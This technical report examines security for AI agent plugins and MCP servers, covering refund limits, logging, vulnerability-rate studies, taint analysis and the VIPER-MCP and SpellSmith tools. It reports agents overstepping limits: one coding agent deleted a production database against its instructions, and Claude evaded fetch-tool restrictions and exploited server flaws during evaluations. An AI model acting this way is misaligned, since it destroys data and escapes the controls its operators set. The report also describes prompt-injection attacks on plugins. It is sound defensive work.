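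The agent made a serious error by deleting the volume without being asked, using a credential meant for another job, and not checking which data the volume held. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user explicitly asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model generates such explanations afterwards, and they may not describe what caused the action.

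Railway's service lacked safeguards that would have limited the damage whatever the cause. Its API required no confirmation and offered no way to undo the deletion, and the same request also removed the backups from view. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) notes that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. PocketOS was also partly responsible because it kept a powerful token in a file and had no recent backup elsewhere.

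Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that each one was "effectively root", with full administrator rights. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts can be largely right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a caller can act, but he does not describe one that permits changes to domains and forbids deleting a volume. A token for the production project might have allowed the same deletion.

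Crane published his account before Railway recovered the data. The Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored it, apparently in full, and quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April. Railway now delays every deletion through the API by 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that these tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But the MCP server's safeguards would not have applied in this incident, because the agent sent an ordinary web request with a token from a file instead of using the server. Changing the API was the better fix because it protects every caller.

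### Reversible deletion and separate test access

The shop can treat deleted attachments in a similar way. When a caller deletes a file, the service hides it and records the time. A separate job, running under its own account, permanently removes the file 30 days later. The plugin's account has no permission to delete files permanently or to shorten the delay. If it could do either, a single stolen or misused credential would be enough to bypass the 30-day delay.

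Saltzer and Schroeder called a similar idea separation of privilege. They reasoned that if an action needs two keys held by different people or programs, a single mistake or a single dishonest person can't do the damage alone. For deleting a whole database, the second key could be a staff member's approval on another device. Crane wants this kind of confirmation, which an agent can't complete by itself. Requiring the caller to type the volume's name would be weaker, because an agent can type a name.

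Delayed deletion has drawbacks. The shop pays to store the hidden files, and it may have to erase some personal data sooner if a customer asks. A delay also doesn't prevent an outage, since an application can fail as soon as its data becomes unavailable. Somebody has to notice the deletion within the time limit, and 48 hours may be too short over a holiday weekend.

The shop should also keep test and production systems apart, with different credentials and preferably different accounts at the hosting company. A coding agent working on the test system then has no credentials that work in production, as long as none are stored in a file it can read.

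### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product, to copy data from hundreds of companies. Drift powers chatbots on many corporate websites and belongs to the sales software company Salesloft. Its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own customers. The published accounts describe stolen tokens and do not suggest that anyone tricked the chatbot's model.

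According to a client alert from the law firm McDermott, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications. The stolen tokens included refresh tokens as well as access tokens, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

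The attackers copied data from Salesforce between 8 August and at least 18 August. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities among the exported records. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers were searching this data for more credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. A key that someone had pasted into a support case could therefore give the attackers access to another system.

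Customers learned of the theft slowly. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that on 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and urged customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the existing tokens, but did not mention that attackers had already stolen them. Google's warning followed on 26 August.

Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform. Salesforce received valid tokens and returned data that those tokens permitted. This case is difficult for complete mediation because a service can check every request and still misidentify the sender. The customers could not control how Salesloft stored their tokens.

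A downstream service can still limit the damage from a stolen token. It can refuse tokens from unfamiliar network addresses, give a chat integration access to fewer types of records, and block unusually large exports. These measures might have reduced the losses, but a chat integration that legitimately reads customer records will expose some of them if its token leaks.

### Limits on rate and value

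Suppose the shop's assistant normally issues about 40 refunds a day, worth $2,400 in total. If the only limit were $500 per call, a thief who had the plugin's credential and sent 100 requests a minute could pay out up to $50,000 a minute. A daily cap of $5,000 would stop this after ten $500 refunds.

The payment service has to total the day's refunds itself, because a thief who calls it directly never runs the plugin's code. The cap should apply to each customer as well as to the whole plugin, or one customer's account could use up the day's allowance and delay everyone else's refunds. If the shop recalls a faulty kettle, refunds to hundreds of honest customers may together reach the cap, so the service should hold any refunds above it for staff to review instead of rejecting them.

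Services should also limit how much data each token can read. A support assistant may look up a few dozen orders in an hour, so a token used to request 50,000 in that time is probably not being used for support. A thief can easily evade an hourly limit by working slowly, and the Drift theft lasted at least ten days. Adding daily and monthly limits reduces how much a thief can take this way.

### Logs that name the user and the plugin

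Each entry in the payment service's log should record the user, the plugin, the order, the amount, the idempotency key and the outcome. The service should also log refusals, because a run of refused order numbers may be the first sign of a faulty plugin or an attack.

A delegated token identifies both the user and the plugin in a form the service can verify. With a shared service account, the plugin can send the user's name as an extra field, but the service should log that name as unverified because an attacker who controls the plugin could send any name.

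The plugin's account must not be able to change the log. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording a breach could replace preventing it, partly because a clever attacker can undo records stored inside the system. Sending entries to a separate machine as they occur makes them harder to undo.

### Unwanted requests without an attacker

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude took unintended actions on other organizations' systems. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL shortening services to get around the limits of its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

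These cases occurred in Anthropic's evaluations and internal use. The website owners had not installed a plugin or agreed to work with an agent, and they could not rely on checks in someone else's tool. The URL shortener cases show this most clearly, because the fetch tool had limits and the model got around them.

Anthropic reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed earlier in the year. It protected the organizations by withholding their names and some technical details. The report is good evidence that such requests happen, but it covers only a selection of cases, so it does not show how often. Even so, an agent that is merely trying to finish a task may exploit a basic flaw or get past a weak restriction, so a service's owner should not leave either in place on the assumption that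 nobody would bother to attack.

### Cost, duplicated rules and services that the shop can't change

These checks need little computing. In the create_refund function, they add a few short database operations to a request that already waits for a language model and a card company. The larger burden is the time developers spend writing the checks, especially if an old service has hundreds of operations with no record-level checks.

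The shop doesn't have to repair them all before it connects a plugin. It can give the plugin a credential that works only for the three or four operations it needs, and repair those first, starting with any that pay money, delete data or disclose it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings". A violation is a reason to examine that part of the design, but the risk may turn out to be acceptable.

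A better objection is that duplicated rules become inconsistent. If the plugin permits refunds up to $500 and someone lowers the payment service's limit to $300, the assistant will offer customers refunds that the service rejects. The shop can avoid most of this by having the plugin check the form of the request and return errors that help the model correct it, while the payment service determines whether to pay. If the plugin needs to know how much a customer can get back, it can query the service instead of keeping its own copy of the rule.

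Two checks also protect less than they seem to if they share a weakness. If the payment service had looked up order 4417 in the same outdated copy as the plugin, it would have approved the $400 too. The service's check was useful because it used a separate record of the charge.

The hardest objection is that a company can't change services it doesn't own. The shop can't rewrite the card company's software, just as PocketOS could not add a delay to Railway's API. But the shop can put its own service in front, as it does here with the payment service, and keep the card company's credential only in that service. The shop can then enforce its limits there, although a caller who finds a copy of the credential elsewhere can bypass them.

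Sometimes the shop can't use such a service. Drift needed its own tokens for Salesforce, and Salesloft stored them. A customer can then only choose the narrowest access offered, keep secrets out of the records the provider can read, and be ready to revoke the connection quickly. Backups with a different provider help when data is deleted. A copy from the previous night would have reduced PocketOS's immediate loss from three months of bookings to one day's.

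If an outside service has no tokens with limited permissions, no idempotency keys and no way to undo a deletion, the developer can leave the risky operation out of the plugin. The plugin can instead prepare the request for staff to submit. This takes longer, but the extra work is small for an operation that staff perform twice a month.

### Requests that are permitted but unwanted

The payment service can still approve a refund that nobody wanted if a hostile attachment prompted the model to request it. For example, a request to refund $80 on order 4417 would pass the service's checks if the amount matches the payment, the idempotency key is new and refunds are well below the daily cap.

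Asking the customer to confirm the refund helps, but less than it would with a payment from the customer's own account. The shop loses the money, and some customers will accept $80 they didn't ask for. The shop could hold the refund until the toaster comes back. It could also have staff review refunds with no written complaint, though this would delay refunds for customers who complained by telephone.

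Some services have even less information for judging a request. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one of the cases Anthropic disclosed, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it might have information about the case and leaving the name and contact fields empty. A form that accepts anonymous tips cannot require proof of identity, and a false tip can look exactly like a true one. Stricter checks would also turn away real witnesses who are afraid to identify themselves.

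If a service can't detect an unwanted request, it can sometimes make the result reversible. For example, a shop can hold refunds for a day so that they can still be cancelled, and hide files instead of deleting them so that they can be restored. But it can't take back a customer's address once an assistant has sent it to a stranger, so operations that disclose data need the narrowest permissions.

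## How common the flaws are, and how they are found and repaired

Estimates of how many plugins have flaws like these range from well under 1 percent to 86 percent. Nearly all the estimates cover MCP servers, because developers have published the code of so many. Writers often repeat figures from two security companies. Equixly's *MCP Servers* (2025) reports command injection flaws in 43 percent of the servers the company tested. Kumar's *MCP Security Statistics 2026* cites this figure alongside BlueRock's finding that 36.7 percent of more than 7,000 servers were vulnerable to SSRF. *MCP-in-SoS*, an academic study by Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), reports weaknesses in 86 percent of the repositories examined.

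Researchers who checked their tools' findings by hand arrived at much lower numbers. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro confirmed only 4.1 percent of a sample of flaws that an AI agent had flagged. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) used a scanner that flagged 1.06 percent of the servers in the public MCP registry for command injection. Correcting for false alarms lowered the rate to 0.18 percent.

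| Source | Sample | What counts as a flaw | Confirmation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equixly | Popular servers, number not given | Command injection | The company's own security tests | 43% |
| BlueRock | More than 7,000 servers | Exposure to SSRF | Demonstrated on MarkItDown | 36.7% of servers |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python repositories | Any finding that matches a CWE entry | Analysis tools and a check by a language model | 86% of repositories |
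| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 flaws flagged by AI | An exploitable flaw, but not missing authentication | A second AI model, then manual review | 4.1% of flagged flaws |
| Kraishan | 14,353 registry servers | Command injection | Manual review of 42 findings | 0.18% of servers |

### What the high figures count

Equixly presents its results as shares of tested servers: 43 percent for command injection, 30 percent for SSRF, 22 percent for path traversal and 5 percent for everything else. These add up to 100, which would be an odd coincidence for shares of servers, since one server can have several flaws and another none. They look more like shares of the flaws that Equixly found. If so, the 43 percent doesn't measure how many servers have command injection flaws. Kumar also lists a second figure of 43 percent, for 13 of 30 vulnerability records from early 2026, which is clearly a share of flaws.

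BlueRock's figure depends on whether a server that will fetch any address counts as flawed. Petri describes many of the 7,000 servers as having the same exposure as MarkItDown, which Microsoft does not consider a significant risk. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* adds that Microsoft rejected OX's report about MarkItDown because the software was working as intended. Someone who accepts Microsoft's position could exclude every server that people run on their own computers with their own permissions, which would lower the rate.

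A figure can also change meaning as people repeat it. According to Kumar's list, Endor Labs found that 82 percent of 2,614 MCP implementations use file operations that are prone to path traversal. In the summary, Kumar restates this as scans finding exploitable flaws in 30 to 82 percent of public servers. But the order-support plugin's fetch_attachment uses such operations, and it would presumably count towards the 82 percent even if it checked the path properly.

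The 86 percent comes from a broad definition. Kumar and colleagues counted a repository if their tools reported at least one problem that maps to a CWE entry. A match does not prove that a server is vulnerable, and the count can include code that no attacker can reach.

The samples also differ. Equixly chose popular servers, while about half of the servers in Kraishan's census had no stars on GitHub, the site's measure of popularity. The rate across all published servers may therefore differ a lot from the rate among the ones people use.

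### How 17,558 flagged flaws became 93

Oliveira and Fiser had an AI agent search more than 19,000 repositories, and it flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. They read several of the reports and found that the agent had flagged every potential issue, although they had instructed it not to. They asked the same model to remove its mistakes, but it kept more than 15,000 of the findings.

The researchers then drew a random sample of 2,287 and gave it to an agent running a different model, which kept 438. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed 93. More than half of the 438 made no sense in context. In some, the agent had reported that SQL injection would let a caller write to a database, even though the tool already let callers do that. Of the 93 confirmed flaws, 26 percent were SQL injection, 22.5 percent let an attacker run code, and 19 percent were path traversal.

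Oliveira and Fiser applied the 4.1 percent to 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 have an exploitable flaw. But 4.1 percent is a share of flagged flaws, not of repositories. The same rate gives about 610 exploitable flaws among the roughly 15,000 flagged flaws from which the sample came, and one repository can have several. In *Stars Don't Save You*, another TrendAI study, 2,259 affected servers had 4,982 issues. The true number of exploitable flaws could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 candidates that the stricter agent discarded.

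The same research links flaws to AI-written code, but the evidence conflicts. Signs of AI-written code, such as decorative comments and excessive error handling, appeared in 42.6 percent of the vulnerable repositories, and the researchers estimate that at least 20 percent of all repositories contain such code. But recorded activity by AI bots was less common in the vulnerable repositories (3 percent) than in the whole collection (8.3 percent).

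### What the correction for false alarms does

Kraishan's scanner compared each server's code with 31 text patterns, and 152 of the 14,353 servers matched a pattern for command injection. Kraishan read 42 of these findings by hand and found that 7, or one in six, were real. At that rate, about 25 servers, or 0.18 percent of all those scanned, would have the flaw. Because the sample was small, the margin of error puts that share between 0.09 and 0.32 percent.

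| Flaw | Servers flagged | Real findings among 42 checked | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without authentication | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
| Unrestricted web requests (SSRF) | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Permissions that are too broad | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
| Unsafe handling of secrets | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
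| Forwarding the caller's token | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |

The correction also moves command injection from fourth place to last in the ranking, and token forwarding from last to fourth. A text pattern can recognize code that copies a caller's token into an outgoing request, but it can't show whether the text that reaches a shell came from the caller or the developer. Kumar cites another audit in which about 78 percent of the alarms from scanners based on YARA, a pattern-matching tool, were false.

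But the correction only removes false alarms and doesn't add the flaws that the scanner missed. Kraishan inspected 120 files with no alarms and found real issues in 2, both involving forwarded tokens. Kraishan calls this 1.7 percent miss rate small, but the scan covered 248,817 files, and if the 120 were typical, about 4,000 files would contain a missed issue. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they are a good reason to treat the corrected rates as minimums.

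Studies that confirmed each flaw individually also found low rates. Hou and colleagues confirmed vulnerable paths in 0.6 percent of the repositories they scanned, though their method also misses some flaws. Together, these results make it unlikely that close to 43 percent of published servers have a command injection flaw that a scanner can find and a person can confirm.

The scanner found no tool descriptions containing hidden instructions like those researchers have demonstrated, although it would miss disguised ones. The most common problem was servers that accept connections from any machine or have authentication switched off.

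### A test of 414 servers on the internet

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested running servers instead of source code. Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including package registries and internet scanning services, and sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection. Four rounds of these messages in July 2026 confirmed 640 MCP servers. A program called Corvus then tested 414 of them, partly by calling their tools with altered arguments and examining the replies. After reviewing the strongest findings by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers.

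Testing a live server can reveal problems that its source code does not, such as a login check that someone turned off during installation. It can also confirm flaws in the code. For example, one server put the text of a document search directly into an SQL query. When Corvus sent an altered search, the reply was far larger than normal. The developer has since released a patch.

Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8 percent) did not use OAuth. Some of these used API keys or fixed tokens instead, although Padilla sometimes calls the 380 unauthenticated. In the 21 July round, 106 of 464 servers (23 percent) let anyone call their tools without a credential. This is not always a flaw, since a server that searches public documentation may not need a login.

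Padilla's choice of servers also makes OAuth look rarer than it is. For ethical reasons, the tests covered only servers that could be reached without authentication. Servers that refused the first messages also dropped out, and these were probably better protected. The audit also excludes servers that run on a user's own computer, which make up 86 percent of all MCP servers, according to a Clutch Security estimate that Kumar cites.

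The 68 reported flaws are good evidence that vulnerable servers are open to the internet, but they don't show what share of servers is vulnerable, because one server can have several flaws. Corvus also flagged command injection in 38 servers and SSRF in 29, but nobody has measured how many of its alarms are false. Padilla inferred one SSRF flaw because a request for the cloud metadata address took 11.9 seconds and a comparison request took 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a blocked connection can also be slow, so this is weak evidence that the server could have obtained cloud credentials.

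Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. A server may therefore be gone before its owner reads a vulnerability report, and the same code may reappear at a new address.

### How taint analysis follows an argument

Static taint analysis, the method Hou and colleagues used to follow untrusted input to sinks, can avoid many of the false alarms that text patterns produce. Suppose the order-support plugin has a tool that shrinks photographs:

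```python
def make_thumbnail(name, width):
    width = int(width)
    source = FOLDER + "/" + name
    command = f"shrink-image --width {width} {source} /tmp/thumb.jpg"
    os.system(command)
```

The analysis marks both arguments as tainted because the model writes them. It removes the mark from width because the int function returns only whole numbers. The mark stays on name and spreads to source, which contains name, and then to command. The last line passes command to a shell, which is a sink, so the analysis raises an alarm and lists each step from name to the shell.

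This repair removes the shell:

```python
    subprocess.run(
        ["shrink-image", "--width", str(width), source, "/tmp/thumb.jpg"],
        check=True, timeout=10)
```

The name can still lead outside the folder. Path traversal needs a separate search, with its own lists of sinks and of checks that count as safe.

A text pattern might also flag a call to os.system that always runs the same command. Taint analysis would ignore that call because no argument reaches it. However, taint analysis can lose track of a value that passes through a database or a file, and it often can't determine whether the developer's own check is sound.

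### VIPER-MCP's two phases

VIPER-MCP, a program by Sun and colleagues, combines taint analysis with a test of whether an agent can trigger the flaw. It looks for command injection, SSRF and path traversal in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code.

In the first phase, it uses the analysis program CodeQL to search a server's code for paths from tool arguments to sinks. An alarm normally identifies only a file and a line, but the next phase has to make an agent call the tool that contains the flaw. A second set of searches therefore finds the function that contains the line and the tool that the function belongs to.

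In the second phase, VIPER-MCP starts the server in an isolated environment and monitors each suspect sink. One language model writes requests, and another acts as the agent and chooses which tools to call. VIPER-MCP rewords the request if the agent picks the wrong tool, and changes the test value if the agent picks the right tool but the value does not reach the sink intact. It carries the best attempt into the next round. In the large survey, Sun and colleagues counted a flaw as confirmed only when the test had a visible effect.

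The survey covered 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, including the one in bytebot. At the time of writing, 67 had received CVE numbers, which identify them in public vulnerability records. The developer of the server lanhu-mcp expected a project number in a web address, but the code accepted any text there and added it to a file path. The agent replaced one suspicious value with an ordinary number, and the program needed five rounds to get past the agent. Checking that the value contained only digits would have stopped the attack in every round.

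The researchers compared VIPER-MCP with two other tools on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws:

| Tool | False alarms among 130 sound servers | Flaws missed among 130 vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 10 (7.7%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |

The other two scanners use less information. MCPSafetyScanner probes a running server without reading its code, and Cisco's scanner evaluates tools mainly by their descriptions.

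The comparison favors VIPER-MCP, because it had found 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers itself. Sun and colleagues attribute the 10 misses to types of flaw that the program does not cover, so all 10 must be among the other 63 servers, a miss rate of about 16 percent. Zero false alarms in 130 servers is a strong result, but a true false-alarm rate of 2 or 3 percent could also produce it.

Results also depend on which model writes and judges the requests. The program triggered flaws in up to 88 of the 130 servers with GPT-5.4-mini, but in at most 2 with Claude Haiku 4.5, because that model refused to help. A full test takes about 15 minutes per server, most of it in the second phase.

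VIPER-MCP does not look for SQL injection, missing authentication or errors in business logic. Akamai reported unsanitized SQL queries, missing authentication and unprotected data in three database servers, and VIPER-MCP covers none of these flaws. One of them, in the server for Apache Pinot, received the maximum severity score of 10. VIPER-MCP would also pass a payment service that approved a $400 refund on an $80 payment, because no value reaches a sink in a dangerous form.

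### What 53 disclosed flaws had in common

Shi and colleagues searched the US vulnerability database and the security reports of 100 popular servers for flaws that had already been reported, and found 53 in 45 servers. Command injection accounted for 27 and path traversal for 9. Forty-three of the flaws (81 percent) were taint-style vulnerabilities, and 40 (75 percent) took effect when the agent called a tool.

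Command injections made up half of the disclosed flaws, but Kraishan's corrected rate for command injection was 0.18 percent of servers. The figures are compatible because the first is a share of reported flaws, not of servers. Researchers also have good reason to look for command injection, since it does serious harm and is easy to demonstrate. A missing ownership check can be just as harmful, but finding it requires knowing who should have access.

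An average repair changed about 204 lines in three or four files, although switching to a parameterized call may take only a few lines. A few extensive rewrites may have raised the average, and developers often change other code in the same update. Shi and colleagues could examine 41 repairs, of which 19 used a safer implementation and 17 cleaned or checked the input. Four left the flaw exploitable. Sun and colleagues consider parameterized calls the strongest repair. A list of permitted values protects only if it is complete, and a path check has to come after the last change to the path.

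Repairs took 37 days on average. Unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when the study ended. Maintainers gave high priority to 33 of the 53 flaws and left only 3 reports unanswered. Equixly got a worse response in early 2025. Developers fixed 30 percent of the problems it reported, called 45 percent theoretical or acceptable, and did not respond to the rest. The later study probably gives a more favorable picture because it includes only flaws with a public record.

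AI tools can find flaws much faster than maintainers repair them. VIPER-MCP tests a server in about 15 minutes, while the average repair took more than a month. Someone also has to check each report, and Trend Micro's experience suggests that an unfiltered list would be mostly false alarms. A volunteer who maintains a plugin needs reports with a confirmed example, a proposed repair and a test.

### Warning the model in the tool's description

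Because repairs are slow, Shi and colleagues proposed a defence that does not change the server's code. Their system, SpellSmith, reads a tool's name, description and parameters and predicts which kinds of flaw the tool might have. It then adds guidance to the description about which arguments could be dangerous and which requests the model should refuse. Before each call, it prompts the model to reconsider the user's intent and the proposed arguments.

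They tested this on GPT-4o with 792 hostile prompts based on the 53 known flaws. The table counts the prompts that succeeded at least once:

| Defence | Successful prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 506 (63.89%) |
| Guidance in the descriptions | 72 (9.09%) |
| Reconsidering each call | 25 (3.16%) |
| Both | 1 (0.13%) |

Guidance in the descriptions helped a lot, but its accuracy mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers deliberately described the wrong type of flaw, 101 prompts succeeded, compared with 72 when they described the right one. Almost any specific warning seems to make the model more careful. Reconsidering each call had a larger effect than the descriptions.

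The flawed code is still there, however. Equixly points out that anyone who can reach an MCP server can call it without a language model, and such a caller can ignore the description. The result may also not hold for other models or later versions of the same model. An attacker can try again with different wording, as VIPER-MCP does. The experiment measured only successful attacks, so it does not show how often the warnings would make a model refuse harmless requests. A description that lists a tool's likely flaws also gives hints to anyone who can read it.

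The method is most useful when a team is waiting for a repair or can't change the code. If the shop learned of a flaw in fetch_attachment on a Friday evening, it could instruct the model to use only file names returned by find_orders. Switching the tool off until Monday would be safer, and customers could still ask for refunds while staff looked at the photographs themselves.

Only 7 percent of the 1,856 tool descriptions that Shi and colleagues collected contained any security guidance. Adding guidance takes little effort and may also prevent accidental errors, such as a model passing a full path where the tool requires a file name.

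### Checks before a release

The shop can sort its checks by reliability. Kraishan suggests letting a scanner block a release automatically for problems it identifies accurately, such as a dependency without a fixed version or a forwarded token. An alarm about command injection should go to taint analysis first, and to a person only if the analysis finds a path from untrusted input to the command. If developers have to dismiss five false alarms for every real one, they will probably stop reading the alarms.

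Human reviewers can then focus on what the tools miss. For a new bulk-refund tool, a reviewer would ask whose orders it can refund, what happens if the plugin sends the same request twice, and which token it uses. An automated scanner has no information about the shop's rule against refunds on another customer's order.

Dynamic tests run the plugin with a fake payment service and fake credentials. The shop can create two test customers and have each one call every tool with the other's order numbers. If the test gets its list of tools from the plugin, it will fail when a developer adds a tool without test data. After installation, another test should contact the public address without a token and check that the request is refused, to catch configuration errors that source-code analysis cannot detect.

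Every repaired flaw needs a regression test, which fails if the flaw comes back. This one covers the function that reads attachments:

```python
def test_link_cannot_leave_the_order_folder(tmp_path, monkeypatch):
    root = tmp_path.resolve()
    order = root / "10428831"
    private = root / "10428831-internal"
    order.mkdir()
    private.mkdir()
    (private / "notes.txt").write_text("private")
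    (order / "photo.jpg").symlink_to(private / "notes.txt")
    monkeypatch.setattr(plugin, "ROOT", root)

    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        plugin.read_attachment("10428831", "photo.jpg")
```

The test places a link in the customer's folder that leads to a neighbouring folder with a similar name. It fails if the function checks the path without resolving the link, or resolves the link but compares only the first characters of the path. The developer should run the test against the old code first, because if it passes there, it does not detect the flaw. A second test should confirm that an ordinary photograph still opens.

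Regression tests should cover the cause of a flaw, not just the reported example. Markdownify's first repair would have passed a test with one numeric private address but failed tests with a host name and a redirect.

### Updating the code that a plugin depends on

A plugin usually contains far more code from libraries than from its own developers. If they don't pin each library to a specific version, an installation next month may include code that nobody on the team has tested. Once versions are pinned, the team has to install security updates deliberately. A tool can monitor new vulnerability reports and propose each update, and the team can run its tests before accepting it.

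An update can also introduce a problem. Kumar describes a version of the package postmark-mcp that secretly copied every email it processed to an outside address. Testing whether emails arrive would not have revealed this, but a test environment that blocks and records unexpected connections might have. A short delay before adopting new versions might also have helped, since other users may discover the problem first.

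Remote MCP servers are harder to control because their operators can change the code at any time. Kraishan compared the published versions of 8,900 servers and found that 41 percent had changed their description, destination or something similar while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's address moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the registry doesn't distinguish them from takeovers, and it doesn't record tool definitions. The shop can store the approved host name and tool definitions and block the server if either changes.

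Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks. TrendAI advises organizations never to rely on social scores. Kraishan found that popular servers were somewhat safer than others of the same size and age, but they also tend to be larger, and larger servers had more problems. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that careless development leads to both the silent changes and the findings, so frequent unexplained changes are a reason to look more closely at the code.

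### Proofs that cover every input

Testing checks a program on selected inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program has a certain property for every input within stated limits. A computer can check each step of the proof.

Writing a proof usually takes far more work than writing tests, so proofs make most sense for small, critical parts of a plugin or the services behind it. For example, it would be useful to prove that the shop's create_refund function never lets total refunds exceed the amount charged, and that read_attachment never returns a file from outside the order's folder.

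Someone has to state the property correctly first. If the refund rule left out earlier refunds, the shop could still pay twice even with a perfect proof. The proof would also rely on assumptions about the database and operating system, such as that two requests for the same payment run one at a time. It would apply to only one version of the code, so the shop would have to check it again after every change, as it does with its tests.
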